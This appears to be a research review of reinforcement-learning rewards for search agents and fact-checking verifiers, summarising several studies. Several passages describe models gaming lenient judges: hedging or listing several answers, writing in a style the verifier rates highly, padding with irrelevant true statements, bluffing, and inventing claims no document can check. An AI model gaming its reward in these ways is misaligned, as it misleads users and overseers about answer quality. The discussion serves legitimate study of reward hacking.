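A model that runs its own searches must decide which results to trust. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to do this while answering questions about pictures, such as how long the bird in a photograph incubates its eggs. This was needed because nearly 45% of the results that an earlier agent of this kind retrieved were irrelevant, and that agent answered incorrectly more than 28% of the time even when it had made a suitable search and found relevant evidence.

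After each search, the agent marks every result 1 if it is useful and 0 if not. During training, GPT-5 marks the same results after being shown the correct answer, and the agent's reward is larger when its marks agree with GPT-5's. The reward is also larger when the agent proposes several distinct searches, and smaller when it searches for something it could have answered without searching. These factors multiply the reward for a correct final answer. If the agent answers incorrectly or abstains, it receives only a small reward for correct formatting.

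A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 questions, answered 65.3% of the questions on one test correctly, compared with 56.4% for a similar agent without these additions. It also searched on fewer questions, 61.4% instead of 80.3%. After training, the agent assesses the evidence without GPT-5.

This method teaches an agent to recognise which results help answer a question, which is not the same as recognising a reliable source. GPT-5 marked a result as useful if it pointed to the known answer, so an unreliable page that happened to be right would have counted as useful. Abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer, so the agent also has a reason to guess when its search finds nothing useful.

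### Exploiting a judge that reads documents

Giving a judge access to documents removes one of its weaknesses, but a generator can still learn to exploit others. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a factual accuracy rating from 0 to 10, using the same verifier and documents, the generator learned to write in a style that the verifier rated highly. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the generator wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question.

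Sathish and colleagues had similar trouble when they showed Qwen3-32B the correct answer and let it judge whether the agent's answer matched. They hoped it would accept different names for the same thing. The agent's replies grew longer, and it began to hedge or offer several answers at once, which the judge sometimes accepted. They went back to requiring an exact match. In another version, the agent received extra reward for good searches but no penalty for unnecessary ones, and it came to search on nearly every question.

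In most of these cases, the models learned to be brief, vague, irrelevant or wasteful. No model in these experiments was reported to have learned to invent more claims that its judge could not check. But the usual measures might miss this behavior, because they count claims the sources contradict together with claims the sources don't mention. A model's overall score could improve because it made fewer contradicted claims, even if it made more unmentioned ones.

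Under the binary reward, the pressure to invent claims that no document mentions depends on the alternatives. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and the documents would contradict any wrong answer. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. An invention that no document mentions earns 1, and so does "I don't know", so training would favour both over the honest attempt. Which of the two becomes more common would depend on how often the model already gives each. Qwen3-8B mostly learned to abstain on short questions, where an uncheckable reply is hard to give. The outcome could be different when a user asks for sources, because post-trained models invent them so often.

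*Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026) rewards a model for declaring a statement derivable, or a program correct, without proof and whether or not the claim is true. The honest alternative is rewarded only when the model can produce evidence that a checker accepts. Models that were better at producing such evidence bluffed less. An honest "I don't know" needs no evidence, so rewarding it makes honesty as easy as bluffing. To make honesty the better choice, the reward must also penalize bluffing, as RLFH penalizes vague statements.

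More direct evidence that lenient verifiers cause harm comes from a different task. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models with 4 billion parameters learned to explain the decisions of rules written as computer code. An exact verifier could score every explanation, but the models trained on rewards from deliberately weakened verifiers. Training with one lenient verifier produced a lower true score than training with the exact reward in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient verifier, built differently, did more harm. A verifier that accepts whatever the documents do not contradict is lenient in a similar way, but no exact verifier exists for open factual questions, so researchers cannot measure the harm there as precisely.

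Most of the models in these experiments have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. But when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the weak verifier, the share of wrongly credited criteria rose about as much as it had for the smaller model. The quality of the verifier mattered much more than the size of the model. The weak verifier agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the strong one on 92%. These verifiers worked from rubrics, but one that reads documents can also misjudge them.

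Researchers could test the gap for obscure inventions fairly simply by training one model with the binary reward and another with a penalty for unmentioned claims. They would ask both for answers with citations and count supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims separately as training goes on. They would also need to look up each citation in an index, because a trial may have taken place even if a page doesn't mention it.
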